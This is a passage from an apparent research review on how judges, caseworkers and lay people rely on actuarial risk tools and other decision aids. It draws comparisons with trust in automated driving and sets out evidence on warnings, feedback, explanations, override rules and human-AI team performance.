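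In some of these cases, staff ignored the tool. One researcher had to abandon a planned evaluation of a violence-risk instrument because staff never used it. But the other steps depend on more than the assessor's willingness. Programmes have long waiting lists or don't exist, and the person who fills in the form is often not the one who arranges treatment. In one international survey, 55% of assessors did not know whether anyone had carried out their plans. Even an assessor who fully trusts the tool can't reduce reoffending by recommending a treatment that the agency doesn't offer. The advice might have helped in these agencies if staff had been able to act on it.

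Viljoen and Vincent still prefer tools to unstructured judgement for predicting reoffending. Most of the evaluations also reveal little about why a tool failed, because they compare outcomes before and after its adoption without recording what staff did with the scores.

### Effects on racial disparities

A tool may change racial disparities through its scores, through the way people depart from them, or through differences in which courts use it. Stevenson found that Kentucky's 2011 law had no effect on racial disparities in detention once she accounted for regional trends. However, De-Arteaga and colleagues cite an analysis of Kentucky in which the gap between Black and white defendants grew after a tool was introduced. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often when the defendant was Black.

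Differences between counties can widen a statewide racial gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. In a hypothetical state, one county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and another has 500 of each. If the release rate rises by 10 percentage points only in the first county, the statewide rate rises by 6.4 points for white defendants and 1.7 points for Black defendants. An analysis that accounts for regional differences would remove this effect from its estimate, although Black defendants statewide would still have gained less. It would not remove the effect of judges who override more often for Black defendants than for white defendants in the same county, so the two Kentucky findings remain partly in conflict.

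In Virginia, disparities appeared both in the scores and in how judges applied them, according to the talk abstract in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021). In Dane County, providing the score had little effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions. But the tool recommended needless cash bail more often for non-white defendants than for white ones, so a judge who followed it more closely would have made the disparity worse.

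The broader evidence is less discouraging. In Viljoen's second review, pretrial detention usually fell for people of colour when agencies adopted a tool, but the studies disagreed about whether it fell as much as for white people. The 10% of judges in the mid-Atlantic city who were more accurate than the tool also did better on fairness, so the two goals don't have to conflict.

In one child welfare example, staff reduced a racial disparity that the tool alone would have produced. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the Allegheny tool did not significantly change racial or socio-economic disparities in which calls workers followed up. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared four years of the workers' decisions with what the algorithm alone would have done. The gap in investigation rates between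 Black and white children would have been 20% with the algorithm alone and was 9% with the workers. In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for what they thought the algorithm got wrong. The effect on accuracy depended on how the researchers measured it, so they could not say whether workers narrowed the gap by missing more children in danger.

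## Which findings from automated driving apply to actuarial tools?

In driving experiments, what drivers hear about a car before using it affects how much they trust it, and the car's performance then changes that trust. A failure they notice lowers their trust, at least for a while. Drivers who trust the car more also tend to watch the road less. Some of these findings apply to actuarial tools, but a driver usually sees within seconds whether the car did the right thing, while a judge may wait years to learn whether a risk score was right, or never learn.

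### What people hear beforehand

In the Munich simulator experiment, drivers who heard a trust-raising introduction took over more than a second later than drivers who heard a trust-lowering one. Some American courts give judges similar advance information in the form of warnings. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case reports that the court required a warning before judges use such scores in sentencing.

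Max Planck Law's *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* describes how 878 American lay people with jury experience responded to the court's warnings when they judged fifty past cases. The warnings changed their confidence and their estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend, but not their bail decisions. The results were essentially the same when the researchers put the warnings in plain language and added that the predictions were not very accurate.

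A yes-or-no decision may not show changes that a reaction time would. If someone denies bail whenever they estimate the risk at above 50%, they will still deny it after their estimate drops from 70% to 60%. The warnings would change decisions only in close cases, and apparently there were too few of those to matter.

Labeling an estimate as an algorithm's also affects how much people rely on it. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, surveyed 1,019 people with experience in law enforcement or legal work. In one experiment, participants read eight defendants' profiles and estimated how likely each was to commit another felony within two years. They then saw a second estimate and could revise their own. The researchers attributed the second estimate at random to a survey of 286 people like the participant, to a judge with over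 ten years' experience, or to an algorithm based on thousands of past records. The number was the same whichever source they named.

The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice,

$$w = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|a - u_1|},$$

where $u_1$ is the participant's first estimate, $u_2$ the revised one and $a$ the advice. Someone who starts at 40%, receives advice of 60% and settles on 50% gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Participants gave the algorithm about 6% more weight than the judge, and the judge about 12% more than the survey. But 79% of them gave the advice a weight below one half, whatever its source.

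Participants' stated views of algorithms were a poor guide to how much they relied on them. Most expressed moderate scepticism in writing. One participant wrote that algorithms aren't very reliable for human behaviour, then changed their estimates to match the algorithm's completely. Another wrote that "Algorithms are good" but gave the advice no weight. The same gap between trust and reliance appears in the driving studies.

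The preference for algorithms also depended on the task. In a second experiment, participants read a recommendation of 2 years for a drug defendant, for whom the guidelines suggested 5 to 15 years, and then chose a sentence. Their sentences were closer to the recommendation when it came from a probation officer or a prosecutor than when it came from a judge or an algorithm. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that people may find leniency more persuasive from a source they expect to be harsh.

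Fewer than 3% of the participants were judges, so these results mainly describe lawyers, paralegals and police officers. Participants also could not tell whether the advice was right, so the experiments measure reliance but not appropriate reliance.

### Whether people notice how accurate a tool is

When Li and colleagues varied the reliability of a simulated car, drivers followed its suggestions about as often as the suggestions were right. The drivers could usually see the junction for themselves, whereas someone predicting whether a defendant will return to court has nothing comparable to look at.

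Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested whether people adjust to a risk tool's accuracy without such a view. They recruited 1,156 people online to predict whether released defendants would miss court or face a new arrest before trial, and 732 others to predict whether borrowers would default on loans. Each person judged 40 real cases, choosing a probability from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. Most saw a statistical model's prediction for each case, and a control group did not. Their pay depended on the score

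$$1 - (p - o)^2,$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

Seeing the model's predictions improved people's scores. For defendants, people working alone averaged 0.750, people who saw the prediction averaged 0.774, and the model scored 0.803. People who saw the prediction therefore gained a little under half of what they would have gained by copying it. For loans, they gained about two thirds.

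Green and Chen also tested whether people relied more on the model when its predictions were better, for both tasks and five ways of presenting the prediction. Reliance rose with the quality of the prediction in one of the ten tests, fell in three, and showed no significant relation in six. Participants' ratings of the model's accuracy didn't match how well it had done on their 40 cases, and their confidence in their own decisions didn't match how well they had done.

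These results show less about learning from experience than they seem to. In eight of the ten tests, participants never found out what happened to the people they judged, so they had no record to learn from. Everyone on a task also used the same model, and whether a given prediction scored well depended largely on chance. A 30% risk prediction scores 0.91 if the defendant stays out of trouble and 0.51 if not, which nobody can know in advance. The experiment shows that people couldn't pick out the model's better predictions. To find out whether they would notice a bad tool, researchers would have to give some people a good one and others a useless one, as Li and colleagues did with cars.

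The other two tests are more like driving, because participants learned the outcome immediately after each prediction. Feedback made their predictions worse, and their average score for defendants was 0.751, almost the same as with no tool. On the first defendant, 42.9% of participants chose the model's figure, but on the other 39 an average of 26.4% did.

Many participants apparently responded to the yes-or-no outcomes by making yes-or-no predictions. After the first case, predictions of 0% became 1.8 times as common for defendants and 2.8 times as common for loans. This cost participants money, because for a defendant whose true risk is 30%, predicting 0% earns an average score of 0.70, while predicting 30% earns 0.79.

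People learn much less from feedback of this kind than from a car's behaviour. A driver who sees the car leave its lane learns something about the car, but hearing that a defendant rated at 30% risk reoffended teaches someone almost nothing about the tool, because three in ten such defendants should reoffend if the rating is accurate. Even among 84 defendants with that rating, the observed share who reoffend would typically differ from the true rate by about five percentage points through chance alone.

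People's reliance did vary with the defendant's race. In the plain version of the pretrial task, when the model's risk estimate was higher than that of unaided participants, people moved half of the way towards it for Black defendants and 12% of the way for white defendants. The two groups also differed in other ways, such as prior arrests, but participants made their predictions more severe for Black defendants however the tool was presented. Green and Chen stress that their participants were lay people and that judges may behave differently.

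Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, also found no benefit from feedback. Their participants, most of whom had served on a jury, predicted whether 50 real defendants from Florida would reoffend within two years. For each defendant, they then saw a tool's yes-or-no prediction, read that the tool was right 68% of the time, and could change their answer. In the first study, 103 people changed 390 of their 5,150 answers, and their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%.

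In a second study, some participants learned the true outcome after every case, and some of these groups saw mostly right or mostly wrong predictions first. Neither the feedback nor the order detectably changed how often people followed the tool. By the paper's counts of predicted and actual reoffenders, the tool was right in 38 of the 50 cases, and unaided participants were right in about 30. People with feedback could therefore have discovered that the tool outperformed both them and its advertised 68%. The groups had only 20 people each, too few to rule out a modest effect, and repeating the 68% figure with every case may have discouraged people from keeping their own count.

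### Professionals with a tool they know

Most of these experiments used lay people. *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) also tested 25 professionals with a background in fields such as psychology and criminology, some of whom use the tool at work, and four criminology students. It compared these participants with 25 data scientists and 393 people recruited online. Everyone estimated the probability of violent reoffending for 11 profiles of released prisoners, which the researchers had blended from real ones. Most then saw the tool's estimate and could revise their own.

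Seeing the tool's estimate generally improved predictions. Among the professionals, students and data scientists, average gains in AUC ranged from 0.01 to 0.09, but few were statistically significant. The professionals and criminology students revised their predictions in 37% of cases, the online participants in 26% and the data scientists in 13%. Professionals can therefore be quite willing to use a tool's advice, at least when no defendant's liberty depends on it.

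Participants' estimates also moved closer to the tool's predictions over time, even the initial estimates they made before seeing its figure. But after three practice cases, nobody told them whether the tool was right. They may have learned from it how to weigh the facts, or simply got used to it. Drivers' trust also grows during uneventful use, but unlike seeing another prediction, a smooth drive is some evidence that the technology works.

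In discussions after the experiment, professionals described a practice that has no counterpart in driving. When filling in the tool, they sometimes lower one answer to offset a high one elsewhere until the total matches their own view of the prisoner. Such a score will match the professional's view whatever the tool's quality, and the match may look like evidence that the tool is reliable.

### When people see a tool fail

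Visible errors also lower trust outside driving. Dietvorst and colleagues found this with a statistical model, and *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarises similar findings from other research. It also reports that people often expect algorithms to perform almost perfectly. The Ulm researchers supposed that drivers expect much the same of automated driving.

The jury-experienced participants who saw mostly wrong predictions first did not react this way, possibly because they already knew the tool was wrong about a third of the time and so were not surprised by errors. Dietvorst's participants had no such figure. This explanation would fit the weak evidence from Ulm that a warning reduces the drop in trust, but nobody has compared the two situations in one experiment.

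When a judge follows a tool's advice to release someone who then commits a violent crime, the mistake may reach the newspapers, but nothing reveals the mistake when a judge follows advice to detain someone who would have caused no trouble. A judge who reacts only to visible failures will therefore lose trust in advice to release people, even if the advice to detain is wrong more often. The bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied behaved similarly: after someone on release committed a serious crime, they became more likely to detain low-risk defendants.

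### Whether trust reduces checking

Researchers can measure how much drivers check an automated car by tracking their gaze. Checking a risk score means reading the file and forming a separate view, and none of the risk-tool experiments described here recorded how carefully people did that.

The indirect evidence comes from whether people catch wrong predictions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved reasoning puzzles with help from an AI system. When a language model explained the system's answers, participants accepted 84.2% of the right ones but recovered from only 16.2% of the wrong ones. When they saw the system's probabilities instead, the figures were 75.8% and 37.5%. Participants working alone solved only 24.6% of the puzzles, so most of them probably missed the errors because the puzzles were too hard for them, not because they were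 careless.

People can also agree with a tool without trusting it. In the study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 71.7% of participants' answers matched the tool's prediction before they saw it, and 77.3% afterwards. Over-reliance does happen, as with the recruiters who favoured a weaker candidate on an algorithm's recommendation. But in these experiments on predicting reoffending, people more often gave the tool too little weight than too much.

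### Errors that people rarely see

Suppose an automated car has one critical failure in 10,000 hours, and its owner drives 300 hours a year. The owner waits about 33 years on average for a failure, and has about a 74% chance of seeing none in the first ten. If the car failed a tenth as often, the owner's experience would probably be the same. In the simulator studies of how trust responds to failure, researchers scheduled malfunctions to occur within a single session. On real roads, drivers' experience mostly teaches them how the car handles ordinary situations.

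Risk tools make errors far more often than automated driving systems. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues report that COMPAS is right in slightly more than 65% of cases, so a judge who sees ten scores a day would see three or four wrong ones. A judge who learned every outcome immediately could estimate the tool's accuracy within weeks. In practice, judges learn outcomes late and for only a few defendants. A judge may find out that a released defendant reoffended if that person comes before the same court again, which is more likely where courts assign cases by name or address. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues therefore regard the instant feedback in their experiment as an upper limit on what judges could learn.

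Judges get no feedback on the form's accuracy from people who stay in jail. Suppose a judge detains 100 people whom the form rates as high risk. Whether 70 of them would have reoffended if released or only 10, she sees 100 people who came to court because they were in custody. Under Laplace's rule, she has no attempts to count, so her estimate of the form's accuracy can't change. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that in such cases one can compare a prediction only with what a human decided, not with what the defendant would have done.

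A judge can even lose trust in an accurate tool because she chose well whom to release. Suppose a form estimates a 50% risk of reoffending for each of 200 people, and the judge releases the 100 who seem safer to her. If 30 of them reoffend, the form appears to have overstated the risk by 20 percentage points. But if 70 of the 100 people she detained would also have reoffended after release, the form's figure was right for the whole group.

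Developers face the same gap, which was behind Litwack's objection and which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses as the selective labels problem. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), a model trained only on released defendants estimates how people behave when a judge has already considered them safe enough to release. Green and Chen, for example, trained and tested their pretrial model only on released defendants, because no outcomes existed for those who had stayed in jail. A published accuracy figure based on such data doesn't measure how well the tool works for the people judges detain.

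Researchers can fill part of this gap by comparing strict and lenient judges, as Angelova and colleagues did. But the comparison can't cover defendants whom no judge releases. For them, researchers try out different assumptions, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on artificial intelligence and judges. Careful drivers don't have this problem, because they can take over and still see whether the obstacle was there.

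### Who bears the harm and which goals count

Drivers who trust a car too much risk their own lives, so they have a strong reason to find out what it can't do, whereas a judge who trusts a risk score too much mostly puts other people at risk. *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2016) compared similar defendants who happened to come before stricter or more lenient bail judges. Detention raised their chance of conviction, mainly because more of them pleaded guilty, and lowered their employment in the formal economy, but had no net effect on later crime.

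Judges have something to lose, including re-election, but mainly from errors the public can see. They have much less reason to find out how often a tool recommends needless detention.

Drivers and the car's designers also largely share the goal of arriving without a crash. A judge, however, may depart from a risk score for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, as Virginia's judges did when they treated youth as grounds for leniency. *Man and machine* calls this the omitted payoff problem. Researchers who treat every decision as a prediction will mistake a judge's other aims for errors or distrust. This problem is much smaller in driving, where someone who takes the wheel for no visible reason usually either feels uneasy or enjoys driving.

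The tool can also contain a choice between goals. In a 2024 article on COMPAS, Engel and co-authors argue that a decision about how to trade the interests of innocent defendants against those of future victims is hidden in the code. They want legislators and courts to make that decision openly. A judge who weighs these interests differently could know exactly how accurate the tool is and still have good reason to depart from it.

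### The four findings compared

| Finding from driving | Does it transfer? | Evidence on actuarial tools and similar aids |
|---|---|---|
| Trust follows prior information | Partly | Warnings changed lay people's risk estimates but not their bail decisions (Max Planck Law); legal professionals gave the same estimate more weight when it came from an algorithm than from a judge or a public survey (Kennedy and colleagues) |
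| Trust follows experienced performance | Not reliably | Reliance rose with the quality of predictions in 1 of 10 tests, and feedback lowered accuracy (Green and Chen); feedback had no detectable effect in groups of 20 (Grgić-Hlača and colleagues); predictions moved towards a tool without evidence that it was right (Portela and colleagues) |
| A visible failure lowers trust | Probably, if people expected few errors | People who saw a model's errors bet on it less (Dietvorst and colleagues); people who knew its error rate relied on it no less after early errors (Grgić-Hlača and colleagues) |
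| Excess trust reduces checking | Plausible but untested | People accepted right answers far more often than they caught wrong ones, but many could not have solved the puzzles alone (*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*) |

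## What helps people rely on a tool when it is right and not when it is wrong?

People tend to accept a tool's right answers more often than they catch its wrong ones. To improve this, designers can tell people more about the tool, add information to each recommendation, or restrict how people may use the tool. Researchers have tested these remedies in driving simulators and on test tracks, but most experiments on decision aids have had members of the public do tasks very unlike those in a courtroom.

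Many remedies change how much people rely on a tool without making them any better at judging when to rely on it. Judge Hale, in the earlier worked example, accepts 90% of a form's right outputs and 70% of its wrong ones, and decides 78 of 100 cases correctly. Suppose a stern warning lowers both shares by 10 percentage points. She then gets 64 + 8 = 72 cases right, because the form is right in 80 of the 100 cases and most of the advice she newly rejects is good. If the warning lowered only her acceptance of wrong outputs, she would get 80 right. General caution makes more sense on a motorway, where missing a failure can do far more harm than intervening needlessly.

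*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance on advice from AI systems. Attempts to improve it helped in 7 studies, did harm in 5 and had no clear effect in 6. Only two of the 22 studies used people with expertise in the subject or in AI, so judges and physicians might respond differently.

### Telling people about a tool's limits

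The Ulm researchers found weak evidence that people lose less trust after a fault if it was explained in advance, but they didn't measure reliance. *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2018) measured both trust and reliance. Participants rode through a simulated University of Warwick campus in a Level 4 car, and 48 of the 56 people recruited finished. They sat in the passenger seat with an emergency stop button and met five hazards per ride, such as a pedestrian who suddenly stepped in front of the car. A weak version of the system could handle one of the five hazards, and a strong version could handle four.

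In the main groups, 33 people rode twice in the same version. Before the second ride, a researcher read them a script about what the system couldn't do and why. The researcher explained, for example, that a cheap camera works poorly in fog, and that the car might not take into account that a pedestrian waiting at a zebra crossing has priority. The table shows averages per person.

| | Weak system, before script | Weak system, after script | Strong system, before script | Strong system, after script |
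|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21 | 21 | 12 | 12 |
| Trust in the system, from 0 to 100 | 32.4 | 65.4 | 54.2 | 70.5 |
| Needless emergency stops | 0.47 | 2.67 | 2.41 | 1.67 |
| Crashes | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

Trust rose in both groups after people learned about the car's flaws. Khastgir and colleagues regard giving people this knowledge as a way to calibrate trust, but the ratings ended up almost equal for two systems of very different ability. The wording of the question may explain this. Participants rated whether the system would do what it was supposed to do "as advertised to you", so a weak system with an honest description could earn a high score. Such a rating can't measure whether someone knows how often the car needs help.

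The behaviour of the people in the weak car is more encouraging. All 21 crashed on the first ride, and 8 crashed on the second. They also stopped the car needlessly more often on the second ride, partly because fewer rides were cut short by a crash. The experiment deducted 10,000 points for a crash and 200 for a needless stop. At those rates, the average person gained about 6,200 points from fewer crashes and lost 440 from extra stops. In the strong car, neither crashes nor needless stops changed significantly.

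Everyone took the uninformed ride first, so some of the fall in crashes may come from having seen the hazards once, not from the script. A control group of 15 people heard no script, and their trust didn't change between rides. However, they switched from one version of the system to the other, and the researchers report no crash figures for them. Most crashes happened because people stopped the car too late, and Khastgir and colleagues suggest that riders also need information about the car's state while it is driving.

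*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar remedy in medicine, with 418 British adults. ("XAI" stands for explainable artificial intelligence.) Each participant saw 15 predictions from a program that looks for melanoma in pictures of skin. Every prediction came with a score estimating its reliability and a map of the parts of the picture that most influenced it. One group saw no example predictions beforehand, while three others saw confident ones, doubtful ones or both. A fifth group also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction although the skin was the same.

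Learning about that weakness had a small effect. The fifth group rated individual predictions differently from the group without examples, but almost the same as the groups with examples. There was no lasting difference in trust in the program as a whole once the researchers accounted for people's general readiness to trust AI. Ratings also came no closer to the program's accuracy over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising, since nobody told participants which predictions were right.

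The set of 15 cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between their trust and the program's measured performance, while the introduction added only about 3%. That gap would differ between sets even if everyone rated every set 70, so the 31% doesn't by itself establish Ventura and colleagues' conclusion that people noticed the quality of the predictions. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the raw trust ratings. Participants also never made a decision with the program's help, so the experiment didn't test whether knowing its weakness improves reliance.

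### Confidence figures and explanations

A confidence figure for each case could show a judge when a form is more or less likely to be right, which a general description of the form does not. Suppose the form is 95% likely to be right in 60 of 100 cases and 57.5% likely in the other 40, so it gets 80 right overall. A judge who is right in 70% of both kinds of case could follow the form in the first 60 and her own view in the other 40, and would get 57 + 28 = 85 right. This works only if the confidence figures are accurate and she does better than the form on the cases where it is less reliable.

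Such displays have done less in practice. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments and found that neither confidence figures nor explanations significantly changed how well people performed with an AI system. They suggest that researchers turn to other remedies.

Explanations often make people more willing to accept advice without helping them spot errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people rejected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the gain came from people accepting more of the right advice.

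The content of an explanation also matters. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a large experiment in which explanations from a language model increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Both give the user something to check, whereas a fluent explanation without them may only persuade.

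Whether an explanation or a probability helps more can depend on how good the tool is. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people who saw explanations accepted more of the right answers, while people who saw probabilities recovered from more of the wrong ones. If the shares measured there stayed the same for a tool that is right with probability $p$, the two displays would produce equally many right decisions when

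$$0.842p + 0.162(1-p) = 0.758p + 0.375(1-p),$$

which gives $p \approx 0.72$. Explanations would be better for a tool that is right more often than that, and probabilities for a worse one. If wrong answers do much more damage than right answers do good, the probabilities would remain better even for a fairly accurate tool.

### Making people pay attention

Driver monitoring is meant to change behaviour directly, whatever the driver believes about the car. A camera or a sensor in the steering wheel detects inattention, and the car warns the driver. On the Volvo test track, this kept drivers' eyes on the road, but more than a quarter of those who had to act still hit the object in front of them. In the Philadelphia crash, the camera recorded the driver as attentive when she was probably looking at her phone.

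Drivers can still miss hazards while staying within the time limits. The system that Nkusi and colleagues used allowed drivers to look away for 5 seconds at a time and 10 seconds in any 30. On the test track, the hazard became visible 3 seconds before impact. With that timing, a driver who uses the whole allowance in two 5-second glances away will miss the hazard entirely if it appears in the first 2 seconds of either glance. That covers 4 seconds in every 30, or 13% of the time. A 2-second limit would prevent this, but it could still leave the driver only one second to react, and it would produce more warnings.

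*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026), an analysis of cars that can converse with their drivers, distinguishes looking at the road from understanding the scene, intending to intervene, and being able to steer. A driver who looks up and says "I'm ready" when the car asks may only be complying. The car could instead ask which lane is open, but answering uses some of the time the driver needs to take over. Feng cites a test-track study in which conversation changed how sleepy drivers felt and how engaged they looked, but its analysis didn't settle whether they took over any better.

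Designers of a decision aid can make people write down their own judgement before they see the tool's. According to *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), a 2021 experiment found that such "cognitive forcing" can reduce overreliance, but that people rate the system less favourably. Ventura and colleagues, summarising the same line of work, add that it can improve joint performance. However, people who have committed themselves to an answer may defend it against good advice. In court, the procedure also puts the judge's first answer on record, so that someone can later check whether she was right when she disagreed with the tool.

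More general obstacles to reliance have a poorer record. The review of AI advisors describes a test of three interventions, including warnings and added friction, for people using advice from language models. All three reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. Some participants became more confident after relying on the advice inappropriately.

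### Limiting how far people can depart from a tool

In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's 2018 experiments on disuse, people made forecasts for money and chose between their own predictions and those of an imperfect algorithm. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. The size of the adjustment allowed had little effect on their choice, which suggests that people wanted some control but didn't need much.

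A limit on adjustments also limits the harm that bad ones can do. If people can move a forecast by at most 5 points, their error can't exceed the algorithm's by more than 5 points. But the limit also restricts how much they can use what they know. In Meehl's broken-leg example, the sociologist could lower the professor's estimated chance of going to the cinema by only 5 points, even after learning of the broken leg. A tool with such a limit therefore needs a separate exception for decisive facts that anyone can verify.

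The experiments involved numerical forecasts, so the idea needs some adapting for yes-or-no decisions. Kentucky's score ran from 0 to 24, with a cut-off between 13 and 14. If judges there could have moved a score by up to 2 points, they could have changed the recommendation only in borderline cases, for defendants with 12 to 15 points.

Designers can also let the software narrow the options and leave the final choice to a person. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) reports that this improved people's decisions. Designers can also build an algorithm to anticipate how workers will deviate from its instructions. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) cites a 2022 study of warehouse packing that showed the value of this approach.

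### Reasons and approval for overrides

Kentucky let judges depart from the recommendation if they gave a reason, and Allegheny County requires a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating a high-scoring call. Kentucky's judges still departed often enough to prevent most of the change the recommendations could have made, while Allegheny's workers still overrode many wrong scores. Neither case shows the separate effect of its rule, because both places introduced the rule together with the recommendations. To test such a rule, an agency could require a reason for departing in some randomly chosen cases and not in others.

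The effect of such a rule depends on which overrides it discourages. Judge Hale makes 14 overrides, of which 6 are right and 8 are wrong. If the paperwork discouraged a random half of them, 3 right and 4 wrong ones would remain, and she would get 79 cases right instead of 78. Discouraging overrides at random can bring her up to the form's 80 but never above it. If she instead had to name a fact that isn't on the form and that a clerk can check, and 5 of the right overrides and 2 of the wrong ones passed this test, she would get 83.

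Requiring approval for overrides in only one direction, as Allegheny does, makes sense if one kind of error is much worse than the other. It also increases the total number of investigations, whether or not staff get better at choosing cases. If staff give written reasons for overrides, an agency can also count how often each reason turned out to be justified. Courts can do this only for overrides that led to a release.

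### Training with outcomes

Showing people the outcome of each case has not trained them well. Goldberg's judges still did worse than a simple formula after long practice with immediate feedback, and feedback made Green and Chen's participants predict worse. Single outcomes are too noisy to teach people where a tool goes wrong. Suppose a form is right in 80% of cases with defendants over 25 and 60% of cases with younger ones. A judge would need about 80 known outcomes from each group to have a good chance of detecting this difference, which would take 8 years at 20 outcomes a year in total. Twenty judges who pooled their records would have enough after about five months.

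An agency could therefore train its staff with pooled results for each type of case. The closest experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe told some participants how accurate the AI system was on the type of case in front of them. The tasks were spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying satellite images and birds, so the experiment doesn't directly apply to courts or clinics. Drivers can learn from rehearsal as well as from statistics, but classroom training about a week beforehand didn't prevent crashes on the Volvo test track.

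### Do people and algorithms together beat the better of the two?

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) analyzed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, to find out whether it is worth combining people with algorithms. The experiments measured the performance of people alone, the AI system alone and the two together. The researchers expressed differences as Hedges' $g$, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. In most cases the person made the final decision after seeing the system's output.

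People with an AI system did much better than people alone ($g = 0.64$), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the system ($g = -0.23$, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If the results are normally distributed, the second figure means that the better of the two alone would beat the combination in about 56 of 100 randomly chosen pairs of results.

On average, combining people with a system beat either alone when people were better than the system ($g = 0.46$), but did worse than the system alone when the system was better ($g = -0.54$). In the experiment with images and reviews, the system was 73% accurate at detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. With birds, the system was again 73% accurate, but people alone were 81% accurate and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better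 at deciding when to trust the system. Actuarial tools are usually closer to the hotel review case, since they tend to predict at least as well as the professionals who use them.

The comparison is slightly unfair to combinations because the researchers picked the better solo performer after seeing the results, and that performer may have been partly lucky. Results also vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor predictor of how any particular tool will perform. An average can also hide differences between people using the same tool. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which AI assistance unpredictably improved some readers' performance and worsened others'.

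Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the numbers. They collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$), and in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI ($g = -0.35$). Hardly any of the papers had been in the 2024 analysis, which makes the agreement between the two more convincing. But the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand, and they left out simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so the new analysis doesn't cover the judge's form.

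Unlike the old analysis, the new one associates explanations with larger gains over people working alone. It also found better results where people and AI divided the work, for example by doing different parts of a task. In 2024, only 3 experiments had tested a planned division, and their average gain over whichever did better alone, people or AI ($g = 0.22$), could easily have been chance. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that these patterns don't establish causes, since studies that divide the work may differ in other ways.

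### Taking the person out of the decision

If a tool is better than a person and adding the person makes its decisions worse, an agency could let the tool decide alone. The case for this becomes stronger as tools improve. In the earlier worked example, the judge was right in 14 of her disagreements with the form and wrong in 24. Even if she overrides the form in all 14, she must defer to it in more than 10 of the 24 to do better than the form alone. If the form is right in 95 cases and their errors are still independent, she is right in only 3.5 disagreements on average and wrong in 28.5, so she must defer in more than 25 of those 28.5.

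People may also become less ready to correct a tool that performs much better than they do, which Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) call a "dominance trap". *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* derives conditions under which people and a tool together outperform either alone, and applies them to seven clinical case studies. The combination could still outperform both despite some uncritical acceptance, provided that people and the tool tended to make different errors.

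A fixed rule for combining a person's answer with a tool's can keep the person's knowledge without asking them to judge the tool. Campagner and colleagues discuss one rule that gives a positive diagnosis only if both the clinician and the algorithm do, and another that gives one if either does. Suppose 10 of 100 patients have a disease, and the clinician and the algorithm each catch 80% of the cases and wrongly flag 20% of the healthy patients. If their errors are independent, the rules lead to the following errors on average.

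| Who decides | Missed patients | Healthy patients wrongly flagged | All errors | Harm if a miss counts ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician or algorithm alone | 2.0 | 18.0 | 20.0 | 38.0 |
| Positive only if both say so | 3.6 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 39.6 |
| Positive if either says so | 0.4 | 32.4 | 32.8 | 36.4 |

Flagging a patient only when the clinician and the algorithm agree produces by far the fewest errors. But if a missed patient is ten times as bad as a false alarm, flagging a patient when either one does causes the least harm. Neither rule helps if the clinician repeats the algorithm's errors, so the clinician needs to judge each case before seeing the algorithm's output.

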